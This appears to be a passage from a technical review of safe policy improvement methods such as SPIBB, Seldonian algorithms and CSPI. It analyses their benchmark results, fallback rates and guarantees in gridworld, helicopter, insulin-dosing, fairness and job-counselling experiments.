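To see how the results depend on the baseline, Laroche and colleagues generated a new random environment for every run. Each had four actions, and each action could lead to four different states. (The main text gives 50 states and the appendix 25, but preliminary tests showed little sensitivity to these numbers.) The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the state that was hardest to reach. The parameter η set the strength of the baseline:

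baseline performance = η × optimal performance + (1 − η) × performance of uniformly random choices.

They then rescaled each result so that the baseline scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 1. This makes small losses look large when the baseline is strong. Suppose the optimal policy earns 0.6 and random choices earn 0.2. At η = 0.9 the baseline earns 0.56, and a policy that earns 0.02 less has a rescaled score of −0.5. At η = 0.1 the baseline earns 0.24, and the same loss gives a score of −0.06.

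With a weak baseline (η = 0.1), Basic RL and RaMDP had the best mean performance and were also the safest. SPIBB was too cautious on small logs but caught up on larger ones. The logs ranged from 10 to 2,000 trajectories.

SPIBB's delay comes from its threshold, which was 10 in this experiment. A weak baseline chooses almost at random among the four actions, so they all reach the threshold after roughly 40 visits to a state. Until then, SPIBB copies at least part of a bad policy. Basic RL can use the data immediately, and it rarely relies on a single misleading observation because the log covers all the actions fairly evenly.

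With a strong baseline (η = 0.9), the order changed. Π≤b-SPIBB had the highest mean, followed by RaMDP, Π_b-SPIBB and, close behind, Basic RL. In the worst 1 per cent of runs, only the two versions of SPIBB were safe. A strong baseline may take a bad action once in 100 visits, so SPIBB needs about 1,000 visits before it treats that action as known. This delay does little harm because the policy SPIBB copies is already good.

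Nadjahi and colleagues found a different order at the same η of 0.9. Basic RL and RaMDP had the highest means, ahead of every version of SPIBB, although both were again unsafe in the worst runs. A difference in design may explain this. After creating the environment, they added a second goal that was easier to reach and collected the logs in this modified version. A baseline that is nearly optimal for the original goal may be far from optimal once an easier one exists. Their baseline could therefore have left much more room for improvement than η = 0.9 suggests, which would make the experiment resemble the one with a weak baseline.

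If that explanation is right, the two studies agree that the unconstrained learner does better on average when there is much to gain, and that the cautious methods beat it or come close when there is much to lose. The cautious methods' advantage in the worst runs is more consistent. Laroche and colleagues found Π≤b-SPIBB safe at every baseline strength and log size they tested, while RaMDP was unsafe over a large region with strong baselines and small logs.

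### Two limits of the comparison

Robust MDP and RaMDP both include a safety test before releasing a policy, but Laroche and colleagues plotted the policies without applying it. The test failed in every run of the benchmark, so with it both methods would have returned the baseline every time, a fallback rate of 1. The curves therefore do not show how these methods behave with a guarantee.

With their tests in place, both methods would have scored exactly 0.4 in the gridworld at every log size. Basic RL's mean was higher, so the tested versions would need more than 10,000 trajectories to match it, if they ever do. Robust MDP would probably need at least 50,000, because its test kept failing below that size.

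The untested Robust MDP policies did even worse than Basic RL. The log contains many visits to the centre of the grid, where the agent can be confident of earning nothing, and few visits near the goal, where the worst plausible environment looks dangerous. The Robust MDP policies therefore stayed in the centre instead of going to the goal, which shows that a policy with the best worst case can still be much worse than the baseline.

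RaMDP performed well only within a narrow range of penalties. Under its theory, the penalty for a state-action pair with N visits should be about 100/√N, but the benchmark used 0.003/√N, which is over 30,000 times smaller. With a coefficient of 0.002, the method behaved like Basic RL, and with 0.004 it avoided the goal, as Robust MDP did. Laroche and colleagues found the best value by measuring true performance in the simulator, which a designer with only a log cannot do.

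The other limit is that HCPI ran at δ = 0.9, a confidence level of only 10 per cent. Laroche and colleagues tried values of δ from 0.1 to 1, but not the usual 0.05, and kept 0.9 because it offered the best compromise between mean performance and performance in the worst runs.

At 10 per cent confidence, the t-test's lower bound is above the estimate. The percentile in its formula is negative, about −1.28 for large samples, so the bound is the estimate plus about 1.28 standard errors, and more noise raises it. In the advert example with 400 test trajectories, a candidate as good as the baseline would pass 90 per cent of the time, and one worse by 0.025 would pass 61 per cent of the time.

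This version of HCPI also broke the rule of testing only one candidate. It formed eleven mixtures of a new policy and the baseline, computed a bound for each on the test data, and returned the one with the highest bound. Its curve therefore shows the performance of an algorithm that needs very little evidence to change the policy. A version with 95 per cent confidence would fall back more often and would probably need more data to catch up with Basic RL, but the benchmark does not show how much more.

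These choices do not undermine the comparison between SPIBB and Basic RL, which has no safety test and no confidence level. However, SPIBB's thresholds were also far too low for its theorem to be useful. None of the cautious methods that outperformed the baseline had a meaningful guarantee at high confidence.

### Softer limits and an estimated baseline

Nadjahi and colleagues used the random environments to test Soft-SPIBB, which replaces SPIBB's threshold with a budget for changes in each state. It outperformed both versions of SPIBB on average and in the worst 1 per cent of runs. This is consistent with the weakness seen in the weak-baseline experiment, because Soft-SPIBB can make small changes before an action reaches any threshold.

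On a stricter measure, the worst 0.1 per cent of runs, Soft-SPIBB was slightly unsafe only with the strongest baseline and fewer than 20 trajectories.

A one-step version of Soft-SPIBB updates the policy only once, which gives it a stronger theoretical guarantee than the full version. In the experiments it was no safer than the full version, and on large logs it did not reach the best performance, a gap that a user could not close by collecting a longer log.

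All these methods need the baseline's action probabilities, which a company may not have if people made the recorded decisions. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* replaced these probabilities with the action frequencies in the log and repeated the experiment at η = 0.9 with 250,000 runs. The estimated baseline performed slightly worse than the true one on small logs, but SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB had slightly higher mean performance when they used the estimate.

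The study offers an explanation for this surprising result. Errors in the estimate make good actions more likely in some states and less likely in others. The learner can then steer towards the states where the errors helped, so the two kinds of error do not cancel out.

Estimating the baseline did make SPIBB's bad runs worse on small logs, as measured by the first percentile, the score that 99 per cent of runs exceed. With few trajectories, SPIBB mostly copied the estimated baseline, and its first percentile was about as low as the baseline's. With around 100 trajectories, its first percentile was close to the one it achieved with the true baseline. Basic RL and RaMDP again had fairly high means, but their first percentiles were often much lower than the estimated baseline's.

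### A helicopter with a neural network

In larger problems an algorithm cannot count visits to each state, because exactly the same state may never occur twice. Laroche and colleagues tested this case with a simulated helicopter, whose state is its position and velocity. The helicopter starts near the bottom left of a square and has nine possible thrusts. An episode ends when the helicopter leaves the square, with a reward between −1 and 10 that is higher for exits nearer the top right corner. Flying too fast also ends the episode, with a reward of −1.

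The unconstrained learner was a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. SPIBB-DQN used a similar network but copied the baseline for actions with a low pseudo-count. Each recorded use of an action adds between 0 and 1 to its pseudo-count, with more added the closer the recorded state is to the current one. For example, a use recorded in a state half a unit away adds 0.5.

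On logs of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 transitions, DQN did clearly worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10 per cent of runs averaged the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN improved on the baseline's mean with any threshold of at least 1, and on its worst 10 per cent with a threshold of 8 or more. DQN never took the lead in this range, so the experiment does not show how much data it would need to do so. SPIBB needed less data than the unconstrained learner to reach any performance above the baseline.

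The 300 runs at each setting came from only 20 independent logs, with 15 rounds of training on each, which limits the precision of these results. In a preliminary test on a single log of 10,000 transitions, DQN averaged 1.7, compared with −0.5 in the main experiment. If the average differs this much between logs, 20 logs give only a rough idea of how often bad logs occur.

*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* used 1,000 logs for each algorithm and added a smaller log size of 3,000 transitions. It also reported improvement rates, which most earlier benchmarks left out. The baseline's mean was 2.27. The unconstrained learner was Double-DQN, a DQN variant that is less prone to overestimating values.

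| Method | Improvement rate, 3,000 | Mean, 3,000 | Improvement rate, 10,000 | Mean, 10,000 | First percentile, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-SPIBB, true baseline | 99.0% | 2.99 | 100% | 3.54 | 2.82 |
| SPIBB, true baseline | 92.8% | 2.85 | 99.2% | 3.34 | 2.39 |
| Soft-SPIBB, baseline estimated by a network | 76.0% | 2.48 | 99.6% | 3.30 | 2.47 |
| SPIBB, baseline estimated by a network | 58.2% | 2.29 | 97.3% | 2.97 | 2.15 |
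| RaMDP | 0.6% | 0.37 | 87.6% | 3.16 | 0.23 |
| Double-DQN | 0.1% | −0.77 | 7.6% | 0.25 | −1.00 |

Noise in the evaluation affects the improvement rates. The study estimated each policy's performance from a limited number of test flights, and the baseline beat its own average in 49.9 per cent of evaluations. A method that copied the baseline exactly in every run would therefore show an improvement rate of about 50 per cent. SPIBB with an estimated baseline did not do much better, at 58.2 per cent, and its mean of 2.29 is almost the same as the baseline's.

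In this task, SPIBB reached a mean of 2.85 with 3,000 transitions when it was given the true baseline, but needed close to 10,000 to reach a similar level with the network's estimate of it. The difference was far smaller in the random environments, where the algorithm could estimate the baseline by counting.

At 3,000 transitions, RaMDP was far behind SPIBB with the estimated baseline. At 10,000, its mean was higher, at 3.16 against 2.97, but its first percentile was still only 0.23, compared with 2.15 for SPIBB. At that size, RaMDP is the better choice only for a user who cares about the mean and not about bad runs.

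In the first helicopter experiment, Laroche and colleagues tried penalties up to 0.1 and found RaMDP far below the baseline at 10,000 transitions. The later study used a penalty of 1 at that size, and RaMDP's 3.16 was well above the baseline. The earlier failure was probably due at least partly to testing too narrow a range of penalties.

In the later study, SPIBB's threshold was 1 at the smaller size and 3 at the larger. With a threshold of 1, the algorithm can change an action's probability after the equivalent of a single visit. Its reliability here was observed experimentally on one task, with settings chosen in advance to suit it.

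### Savings measured against SPIBB alone

Engelen and colleagues recently tested whether pooling visits and deleting useless actions reduces the data that SPIBB needs. They ran 1,024 trials in each environment and found savings of a hundredfold or more in some tasks. The taxi task was the only one in which both techniques had an effect, and using them together saved the most.

The experiments did not include an unconstrained learner, so these savings are relative to ordinary SPIBB and do not show that the matching size fell by a factor of 100. An unconstrained learner could also skip the useless actions and use the pooled visits, which would remove many of the rare pairs that cause its worst runs. Both learners would then need less data, and the gap between them could narrow or widen.

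Galesloot and colleagues compared SPIBB with and without a *shield*, their filter against risky actions. They also shielded DUIPI, a method that lowers the estimated value of uncertain actions according to their variance. They ran 1,000 trials on each of four benchmarks, which ranged from a 26-state boat task to a simplified Pac-Man with about 118,000 states.

The shielded versions needed smaller logs to reach the same performance as the ordinary ones, and both performed similarly on large logs. Galesloot and colleagues do not report how many times smaller the logs could be. The effect was largest in Pac-Man, where the worst 10 shielded runs had a higher average than all the unshielded runs at every log size.

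Part of this gain comes from falling back on a better policy, because the shield also removes dangerous actions from the baseline. A shielded method therefore differs from the policy that collected the log even if it has learned nothing else. The baselines were also fairly weak. Three were half sensible rule and half random choices, and the one in the boat task was 95 per cent random. The shield would have less to correct in a baseline that already avoids danger.

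In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it. On small logs, the shielded methods learned to avoid the holes but never reached the goal, and they scored just above zero. The unshielded methods also missed the goal, and they fell into holes.

### Learners that already stay close to the data

Basic RL and DQN are fully unconstrained, since they have no safety test and nothing keeps them close to the baseline. Many current methods for learning from logs also lack a safety test, but they do keep the learned policy close to the recorded behaviour, so they fit neither group in the 2019 comparison.

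TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu introduced in 2021, is a simple example. For each recorded state s and action a, it trains a policy π to maximise

α × estimated value of π(s) − (distance between π(s) and a)²,

after scaling the value to a standard size. The weight α sets the balance. When it is small, the policy imitates the average recorded action. When it is large, the policy follows the value estimates even where the log contains nothing similar. IQL, from 2022, learns its values only from actions in the log and then imitates those actions, giving more weight to the ones with better estimated results.

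Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, measured the effect of weakening this tie. They trained TD3+BC on nine simulated locomotion tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of logs on which a score of 100 corresponds to an expert policy. The table groups their results by T, which is half of α. A larger T means a weaker tie.

| T | Mean score | Share of task settings scoring below 20 |
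|---|---|---|
| up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 0% |
| 1.5 to 10 | 41.9 | 28% |
| 10 to 40 | 19.3 | 67% |

As the tie weakened, the scores collapsed much as DQN's did on the helicopter. With a strong tie, no setting scored below 20. A learner with no formal guarantee can therefore avoid many of the severe failures that made SPIBB look good by comparison.

The tie is equally strong in well-recorded and poorly recorded states, whereas SPIBB relaxes its tie as the counts grow. Unlike SPIBB's, the tie also comes without a δ or any limit on the loss relative to the baseline.

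Staying close to the data can also limit performance, as falling back does. Choi and colleagues trained a chain of four policies, keeping the first close to the log and each later one close to the policy before it. For T between 1.5 and 10, the last policy averaged 79.9, compared with 66.6 for ordinary TD3+BC in its best range. The last policy was also further from the recorded actions than the TD3+BC policy, so distance from the log does not by itself make a policy bad. Keeping the later policies close to the first one instead gave similar average results, better on some tasks and worse on others.

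The SPIBB benchmarks therefore probably overstate how well a cautious method would compare with a current offline learner on small logs. Part of SPIBB's lead over DQN came from staying near the data, which TD3+BC also does. Such a learner might match SPIBB at some log size even in tasks where SPIBB led DQN at every size. None of the SPIBB experiments described here included TD3+BC or IQL, so the size of any overstatement is unknown.

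The D4RL results are not enough to judge safety either. Choi and colleagues trained with four random seeds per setting, but always used the same log for each task. A high-confidence guarantee concerns how results vary from one log to another, and measuring the worst 1 per cent of runs takes at least hundreds of different logs.

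## Measured solution rates under behavioural constraints

The SPIBB benchmarks report average performance and the worst runs, but seldom how often a method leaves the baseline unchanged. Seldonian algorithms return either a solution that passes a test on every constraint or No Solution Found (NSF), and experiments with them plot the solution rate. The constraints don't have to involve performance, so a returned policy can satisfy them all and still perform worse than the baseline.

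### Insulin doses for a simulated patient

Thomas and colleagues tried out their 2019 framework on a calculator that tells a person with type 1 diabetes how much insulin to inject before a meal:

dose = (blood glucose − 108) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR.

Glucose is in milligrams per decilitre and carbohydrate in grams. CF and CR are settings that a doctor adjusts for each person. With a glucose reading of 158, a 60-gram meal, CF = 12.5 and CR = 10, the dose is 4 + 6 = 10 units. Lowering CR to 8.5 raises the dose to about 11 units. Setting CR too low often causes dangerously low blood sugar, and setting it too high keeps blood sugar high.

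The patient was one adult in a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. Each trajectory covered one day, with three meals of random size at random times. The baseline drew new settings every day, with CR between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15. The return penalised departures from 108, and penalised those below it twice as heavily as those above. The constraint counted only departures below 108, and δ was 0.05.

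The algorithm tested 27 ready-made candidates on the whole log instead of splitting the data. Each candidate was a smaller range of settings covering a quarter of the original area. To allow for the extra tests, the algorithm divided δ by 28, one share for each candidate and one for the baseline. In large samples, each bound then lies 2.9 standard errors from its estimate, compared with 1.65 for a single test.

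The settings change only once a day, so each trajectory has a single importance ratio. The weights cancel out in the version of importance sampling used here, so the estimate for a candidate is a plain average over the days when the settings fell within its range. A log of 75 days contains about 19 such days for each candidate. An approximate model, based on a similar simulated patient, removed some of the remaining noise.

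Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials at each log size, from 5 days to a year. The algorithm released its first new policies with about one month of data and released them frequently from roughly 75 days. It released one in every trial from about five months onwards (the paper also gives this point as "roughly 180 days", which is closer to six). No released policy increased low blood sugar. With no failures in 200 trials, the true failure rate at any one log size is probably below 1.5 per cent. The constraint did not require a higher expected return than the baseline, but every released policy had one, so the improvement rate equalled the solution rate.

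The comparison learner used the same estimates and 27 candidate policies, but always chose the policy with the highest estimated return. On small logs, its choices often increased low blood sugar, even though the return penalised this. With logs of roughly 75 days or more, at least 95 per cent of the policies it chose were safe.

Thomas and colleagues conclude that the guarantee required little extra data here, because the algorithm with a safety test began to release policies frequently at about the data size where the learner without one became reliable. Still, with between 75 days and five months of data, the safety test rejected every candidate in some trials, although the learner without a test was nearly always safe at those sizes.

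### Other limits and other patients

In one variant, with 32 trials per data size, the constraint counted only the time spent below 70 mg/dL, and the algorithm needed more data before it released a policy. The baseline patient spent about 1 per cent of the day, or 15 minutes, below that level, so a typical day provides little evidence about whether a new policy is safer. The original measure also registered milder dips.

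Another variant forbade any increase in the time spent above 180 mg/dL. The algorithm returned NSF in every trial, even with a year of data. Thomas and colleagues checked all 27 candidates and found that each either broke the constraint or lowered the expected return. They describe the result as ideal behaviour.

That description is slightly too favourable, because the published procedure tests only the constraint. A candidate that reduced high blood sugar but lowered the return could have passed. If any such candidates existed, the log was probably too small to confirm the reduction, and the fallbacks were partly due to luck.

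The same experiment on all ten of the simulator's adults gave similar results. For eight of them, no policy could increase the return while meeting the limit on high blood sugar, and the algorithm typically returned No Solution Found (NSF). A fallback rate near 1 was therefore correct for most of these patients.

### Hoeffding's inequality and the t-test

Thomas and colleagues used synthetic data on job applicants to compare tests based on Hoeffding's inequality and on the t-test. The algorithms predicted each applicant's aptitude from the quality of a résumé. The constraint required the average prediction errors for two groups to differ by at most 0.1, with δ = 0.05.

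The version with Hoeffding's inequality needed around 300,000 applicants to return a solution in more than half of trials, compared with around 10,000 for the version with the t-test. In 200 trials at each sample size, the Hoeffding version never violated the constraint, and the t-test version violated it at a rate below δ.

The two margins explain the thirtyfold difference. The limit applies in both directions, so δ is split equally between them. With m test values, Hoeffding's margin is 1.36b/√m, where b is the range of possible values, and the t-test's is about 1.96s/√m, where s is their standard deviation. To reach the same margin, the Hoeffding version needs 0.48(b/s)² times as much data as the t-test version. This factor is 30 when the range is about eight times the standard deviation, which is common when extreme errors are possible but rare.

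A limit in both directions also keeps the solution rate at zero for longer, because even a candidate that treats the two groups exactly alike fails until the margin is below 0.1. A test against a baseline has no such fixed threshold, since a large enough gain can make up for a wide margin.

### A curve that stops at 80 per cent

UMass Amherst's regression tutorial requires its algorithm to find a line whose mean squared error lies between 1.25 and 2.0, with δ = 0.1 for each limit. The lower limit is artificial and forces the algorithm to predict less accurately than it could. The experiment used 1,000 trials at each of twelve dataset sizes, doubling from 32 data points to 65,536.

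At 32 points the algorithm returned no solution. A solution can pass both tests only if the margin is below 0.375, half the width of the permitted range. If the prediction errors are roughly normal, that requires about 60 test points, or 100 points in total with the tutorial's 40/60 split. Beyond that size the solution rate rose and then settled around 80 per cent, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. This is close to the levelling-off formula's 79 per cent.

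The squared errors of the returned solutions also fit the formula, in which the search moves closer to the limit as the data grow. On small datasets, the errors lay near the middle of the permitted range, because only solutions far from both ends could pass. With more data, the errors fell towards 1.25.

The approximation behind the formula also predicts that about 0.1 per cent of runs end in failure. For a run to fail, the training data must make a solution look better than it is by more than the doubled margin, which happens in about 1.8 per cent of runs, and the test data must then fail to reveal the mistake. The highest failure rate in the tutorial was 0.5 per cent, or five runs in 1,000. Skew in the squared errors may explain some of the excess, but both figures are far below the permitted 10 per cent.

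Within a trial, each larger dataset contained all the smaller ones. This makes the curves smoother, but it also means neighbouring points are not independent evidence of the plateau.

### Student grades under five definitions of fairness

The solution rate sometimes reaches 100 per cent. Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict from nine entrance exams whether a student's average grade would be at least 3.0. They applied five definitions of fairness between men and women, one at a time, with δ = 0.05 and 250 trials per dataset size. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E* later repeated the experiment with newer software and 50 trials per dataset size.

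| Definition | What must be similar for men and women | Limit in 2019 | Limit in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Share predicted to do well (ratio) | at least 0.8 | at least 0.8 |
| Demographic parity | Share predicted to do well (difference) | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Equal opportunity | Share of strong students wrongly predicted to do badly | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Predictive equality | Share of weak students wrongly predicted to do well | 0.20 | 0.20 |
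| Equalised odds | Both kinds of error, differences added | 0.35 | 0.35 |

In the original experiment, the Hoeffding and t-test versions both returned solutions consistently once they had enough data, and both kept their failure rates below 5 per cent for every definition. The repeat experiment used only the t-test version, which reached a solution rate of 1.0.

A rough calculation shows how the definition affects the start of the curve. The algorithm computes a separate interval for each group's rate and then combines them. Demographic parity involves two rates, each with half of δ. If the groups are equally large and about half of each gets a positive prediction, the combined margin is about 3.2/√m, where m is the number of test points. This margin falls below 0.20 at about 250 test points and below 0.15 at about 450. Equalised odds involves four rates, each estimated from about a quarter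 of the data, and needs about 800 test points even with its looser limit of 0.35.

Seldonian ML found that its algorithm needed slightly less data than the 2019 version, and attributes the reduction to a different method of searching for candidates. For demographic parity, the looser limit is another likely cause, since it alone would cut the data needed to start returning solutions by over 40 per cent. The other four limits did not change, so any reduction under those must come from the search method or the different type of model.

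Combining separate intervals may also explain why these curves reached 1.0 and the tutorial's did not. Adding two margins overstates the uncertainty, because the errors in the two groups partly cancel. This delays the first solutions. But the search uses the same overstated margin to choose a candidate, so the candidate is further inside the limit than it needs to be, which raises the eventual solution rate. For demographic parity with a 40/60 split, the levelling-off formula gives about 98 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for a single direct test at the same δ. For equalised odds it gives over 99 per cent.

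The learners without a safety test always returned a classifier. In the repeated experiment, Fairlearn, a widely used method for fair classification, came close to the best accuracy at almost every dataset size, while the Seldonian algorithm needed the most data to reach that level. But Fairlearn repeatedly violated the constraints, and under the disparate impact constraint it did so with high probability at most dataset sizes. Its accuracy on small datasets therefore came partly from violating constraints that the Seldonian algorithm had to satisfy.

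### Loan decisions

RobinHood (2019) applies the same procedure to contextual bandits, where each person receives one decision and the log contains only that decision's result. One experiment, on loans, required the policy to approve men and women at rates differing by no more than 0.23. The training sets ranged from 90 to 400 applicants, with 60 per cent of each reserved for the safety test.

RobinHood returned solutions within this range, and its reward steadily approached that of learners without a safety test. Those learners also soon became fair, so the best policies were probably well within the limit.

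A safety test on a small log can favour policies that treat nearly everyone the same, because their approval rates vary less from sample to sample, which makes the margin smaller. With 90 applicants, the test uses 54 of them. A policy that approves half of each group then has a combined margin of about 0.43, so it would fail even though its approval rates are identical. A policy that approves 95 per cent of each group has a margin of about 0.19 and could pass. With 400 applicants, the margin for the policy that approves half falls to about 0.20, and it could pass too.

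*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) notes that RobinHood is hard to apply to large datasets with many variables because it searches by trial and error, without using gradients. This limitation affects the quality of the candidate policy, and more data alone would not remove it.

### Effects that appear years later

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* introduces ELF, a classification algorithm whose constraints concern the later effects of predictions on people's lives, for example when a prediction determines who receives financial aid. The experiments used records of young people in foster care in the United States and predicted whether each would find a full-time job. Two constraints, one for White and one for Black youth, required the average later outcome to be better than under the existing classifier, each with δ = 0.1. A third constraint required at least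 75 per cent accuracy.

In 500 trials at each dataset size, ELF never returned a solution when it had fewer than 1,000 records. With 4,096 records, it returned one in 91 per cent of trials, and the rate kept rising with more data. None of its solutions broke the constraints on later outcomes. The comparison methods, which included ordinary logistic regression and algorithms for other definitions of fairness, always broke at least one constraint. With 1,000 records, ELF was 83 per cent accurate, compared with over 90 per cent for the other methods, but it approached their accuracy as the data grew.

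The later outcomes were synthetic. Each was a weighted sum of the prediction, with weight α, and random noise, with weight 1 − α. The figures above are for α = 0.9. The solution rate at each data size fell as α fell, but ELF still returned solutions for every α above zero if it had enough data.

The amount of data needed rises steeply as α falls. For Black youth, the noise had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If half of all predictions are positive, outcomes have a standard deviation of about 0.46 at α = 0.9 and 0.90 at α = 0.1. At the lower α, the same change in predictions has one ninth of the effect and outcomes vary nearly twice as much, so confirming an improvement takes about 300 times as much data. Importance weighting would add further noise. Many real predictions probably have only a small influence on someone's life years later, so the rate of 91 per cent at 4,096 records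 is likely to be optimistic in practice.

Collecting the records also takes time, because a bank that measures its customers' savings two years after a loan decision must wait two years for each record. If ELF returns NSF, the bank has to wait again for new data, and by then the oldest records may no longer describe its customers.

### Several constraints at once

Adding a constraint does not make a given candidate more likely to pass, and usually makes it less likely. How much the constraint lowers the solution rate depends on whether it limits the best solution.

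In the tutorial, the upper limit of 2.0 matters only on small datasets. On large ones, the search settles near the lower limit of 1.25, so the test of the upper limit almost never fails. The plateau of 80 per cent is therefore due to the lower limit alone.

Two constraints that both limit the solution would lower the solution rate further. If each behaved like the tutorial's lower limit and their errors were independent because they concerned separate groups of people, the plateau would be 0.79², or about 63 per cent. With three such constraints, it would be about 50 per cent. ELF's 91 per cent is well above 63 per cent, which suggests that its two constraints on later outcomes left some room around the best solution.

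The solution rate also depends on δ. In the Seldonian framework, each constraint has its own δ, so two constraints at 0.1 allow a total error probability of up to 20 per cent. A user who wants no more than 10 per cent overall must set each to 0.05. As with a single constraint, the stricter δ delays the first solutions but raises the plateau, from 63 to 72 per cent in the example with two limiting constraints.

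Some combinations of constraints have no solution. In the job applicant problem, no line can give both groups similar average predictions and similar average errors, because the groups' actual aptitudes differ.

The insulin experiments show that the effect of adding a constraint can depend on the baseline. With the original range of settings, every change that reduced low blood sugar increased high blood sugar, so forbidding an increase in either would have blocked any useful change. Thomas and colleagues then tried a much worse starting range, with CR between 20 and 30 and CF between 5 and 10. From there, the algorithm needed little data to find policies that reduced both problems, even though its only constraint was on low blood sugar, so a second constraint would have ruled out far less. Several requirements are easier to satisfy together when the baseline is poor, because a well-adjusted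 policy may improve on one only by getting worse on another.

### One dataset in place of the population

The insulin, job applicant and tutorial experiments could generate as much new data as needed. The tutorial tested each solution on about 6.5 million new data points. The student and loan experiments each drew the training sets for every trial from a single real dataset, so their true solution and failure rates for new people could differ from the measured ones.

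Overlap between trials is one source of error, because two random training sets of 20,000 students, drawn from 43,303, share about 9,200. Averages computed from such sets vary about 27 per cent less than averages from new samples would. The curves for large training sets therefore understate how much results would differ between universities or years of admission, even if all students came from the same population. The effect is negligible for training sets of a few hundred.

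The evaluation, by contrast, could exaggerate the failure rate, because each trial judged the classifier on students left out of the training set. If a large training set happens to contain too many strong female students, the remainder contains too few, so a fair classifier can look unfair. The measured rates still stayed below δ, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the tests worked on this dataset.

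The loan evaluation was imprecise. Each policy was judged on about 600 applicants. If the two groups are equally large and the policy approves half of each, the measured difference between their approval rates has a standard error of at least 0.04. That is sizeable relative to the limit of 0.23, so a policy near the limit could easily fall on the wrong side of it by chance. There were also only 50 trials, so a failure rate of 5 per cent means only two or three failed runs.

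In another test on the student records, Thomas and colleagues predicted each student's grade after training on all the others. Their algorithm returned a solution in all 43,303 runs, but any two training sets differed by only one student. The result is therefore close to a single success repeated 43,303 times, and it provides almost no evidence of how often the algorithm would fail to return a solution on a new dataset of the same size.

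## Treatment-assignment simulations that count improvements and mistakes

Many policies make only one decision about each person, such as whether to offer a discount or which kind of job counselling to provide. The data contain one record per person, with their characteristics, the treatment they received and the outcome. Each record has a single importance ratio, so the weights cannot multiply over many steps. If a coin toss decided who got the treatment, a person's weight is 2 when they received what the new policy would have given them, and 0 otherwise. Fallbacks in this setting come from small gains, noisy outcomes and badly chosen candidate policies, not from the heavy-tailed weights that long sequences produce.

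### Testing the difference on the same people

The 2015 method compares the new policy's estimated performance with a fixed number. Cho et al. and Sawarni et al. instead use the same records to estimate the difference in performance between the new policy and the baseline. A person for whom both policies choose the same treatment adds zero to this difference, so chance variation among such people cannot affect the test.

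Suppose half of all people have a good outcome, scored as 1, and the rest score 0. A new policy changes the treatment of one person in ten and raises the share of good outcomes by 2 percentage points. The weighted outcomes used to estimate the new policy's performance have a standard deviation of about 0.87, compared with about 0.45 for those used to estimate the difference between the new and existing policies. With 2,000 test records and δ = 0.05, the fallback rate is about 73 per cent when the test compares the new policy's performance with a fixed number and about 36 per cent when it tests the difference.

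The advantage shrinks as the policies disagree about more people. In this example, the estimated difference is the noisier of the two estimates when the policies disagree about more than 37.5 per cent of people. The fixed-number test is then more precise, but only because it treats the baseline's performance as known.

### Choosing a cutoff that is likely to pass

Cho and colleagues study threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score, such as a predicted benefit or a measure of risk, is at least some cutoff c. Two such policies differ only in how they treat people whose scores lie between their cutoffs. The paper's first method, CSPI (calibrated safe policy improvement), has four steps.

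1. It uses a fifth of the data to estimate each cutoff's gain over the baseline and the noise in that estimate. The estimator is doubly robust, with a regression as its model of the outcomes.
2. It puts both figures into the pass-probability formula to estimate the cutoff's chance of passing the safety test.
3. It multiplies this chance by the estimated gain and proposes the cutoff with the highest product.
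4. It tests that cutoff on the remaining four fifths.

The 2015 search only predicts whether a policy will pass or fail. Suppose one cutoff has an estimated gain of 0.06 and a 55 per cent chance of passing, and another has a gain of 0.05 and a 95 per cent chance. The 2015 search predicts that both will pass and proposes the first. CSPI proposes the second, because 0.95 × 0.05 is larger than 0.55 × 0.06.

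One of the synthetic designs shows how much the choice of cutoff can affect the chance of passing. Scores run evenly from −2 to 2. The treatment lowers the outcome by 2 for people with scores below −1.5, raises it by 4 for those above 1.5, and makes no difference on average to the people in between. The baseline treats everyone. Any cutoff from −1.5 to 1.5 gains 0.25 on average, because it withholds treatment from the eighth of people whom it harms. However, a cutoff of 1.5 also withholds treatment from the middle three quarters, which adds noise but no average gain. With 4,000 test records, the cutoff of −1.5 has a 64 per cent chance of passing and the cutoff of 1.5 has a 19 per cent chance, according to a normal approximation.

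### Detection rates and error rates for cutoffs

Cho and colleagues ran 500 simulations at each of several values of δ between 0.01 and 0.2. They compared their methods with t-test and concentration-inequality versions of the 2015 method, both adapted to test differences. In two synthetic designs where better policies existed, their methods passed a cutoff more than twice as often as the t-test version at δ = 0.05. At the strictest δ, the average improvement from their methods was at least four times as large.

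Much of this advantage probably comes from the regression. The simulated outcomes depended heavily on two characteristics besides the score, and the regression had exactly the right form to predict their effect. A regression of the wrong form would help less. In the design where the treatment effect rises steadily with the score, the regression adjustment removes about 64 per cent of the variance of the difference. For the best cutoff and 4,000 test records, this raises the chance of passing from 33 to 64 per cent, close to the doubling in the simulations.

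The concentration-inequality form never changed the policy, although at least half of the available cutoffs were better than the baseline. Its margin was too large. With 4,000 test records, the margin is about 2.6, while the best cutoff in the steadily rising design gains only 0.5. Reducing the margin to 0.5 would require more than 100,000 test records.

They also used real data on 33,797 unemployed people in France who had been randomly assigned to privately or publicly run job counselling in an experiment. The outcome was whether the person found work within six months. Age served as the score, and the baseline gave everyone private counselling. Each simulation drew 25,000 records with replacement. The new methods passed a cutoff about 50 per cent more often than the t-test form, again at δ = 0.05. The concentration-inequality form needed an estimated rise in employment of nearly 10 percentage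 points to change the policy, and again it never did.

Cho and colleagues attribute the smaller advantage on the French data to the machine-learning model they used there, which approaches the true relationship more slowly than a correctly specified linear regression. The type of outcome may also matter, because personal characteristics are often poor predictors of whether someone will find work. If a fifth of people find work and nothing predicts which ones, the adjustment removes only about a fifth of the variance.

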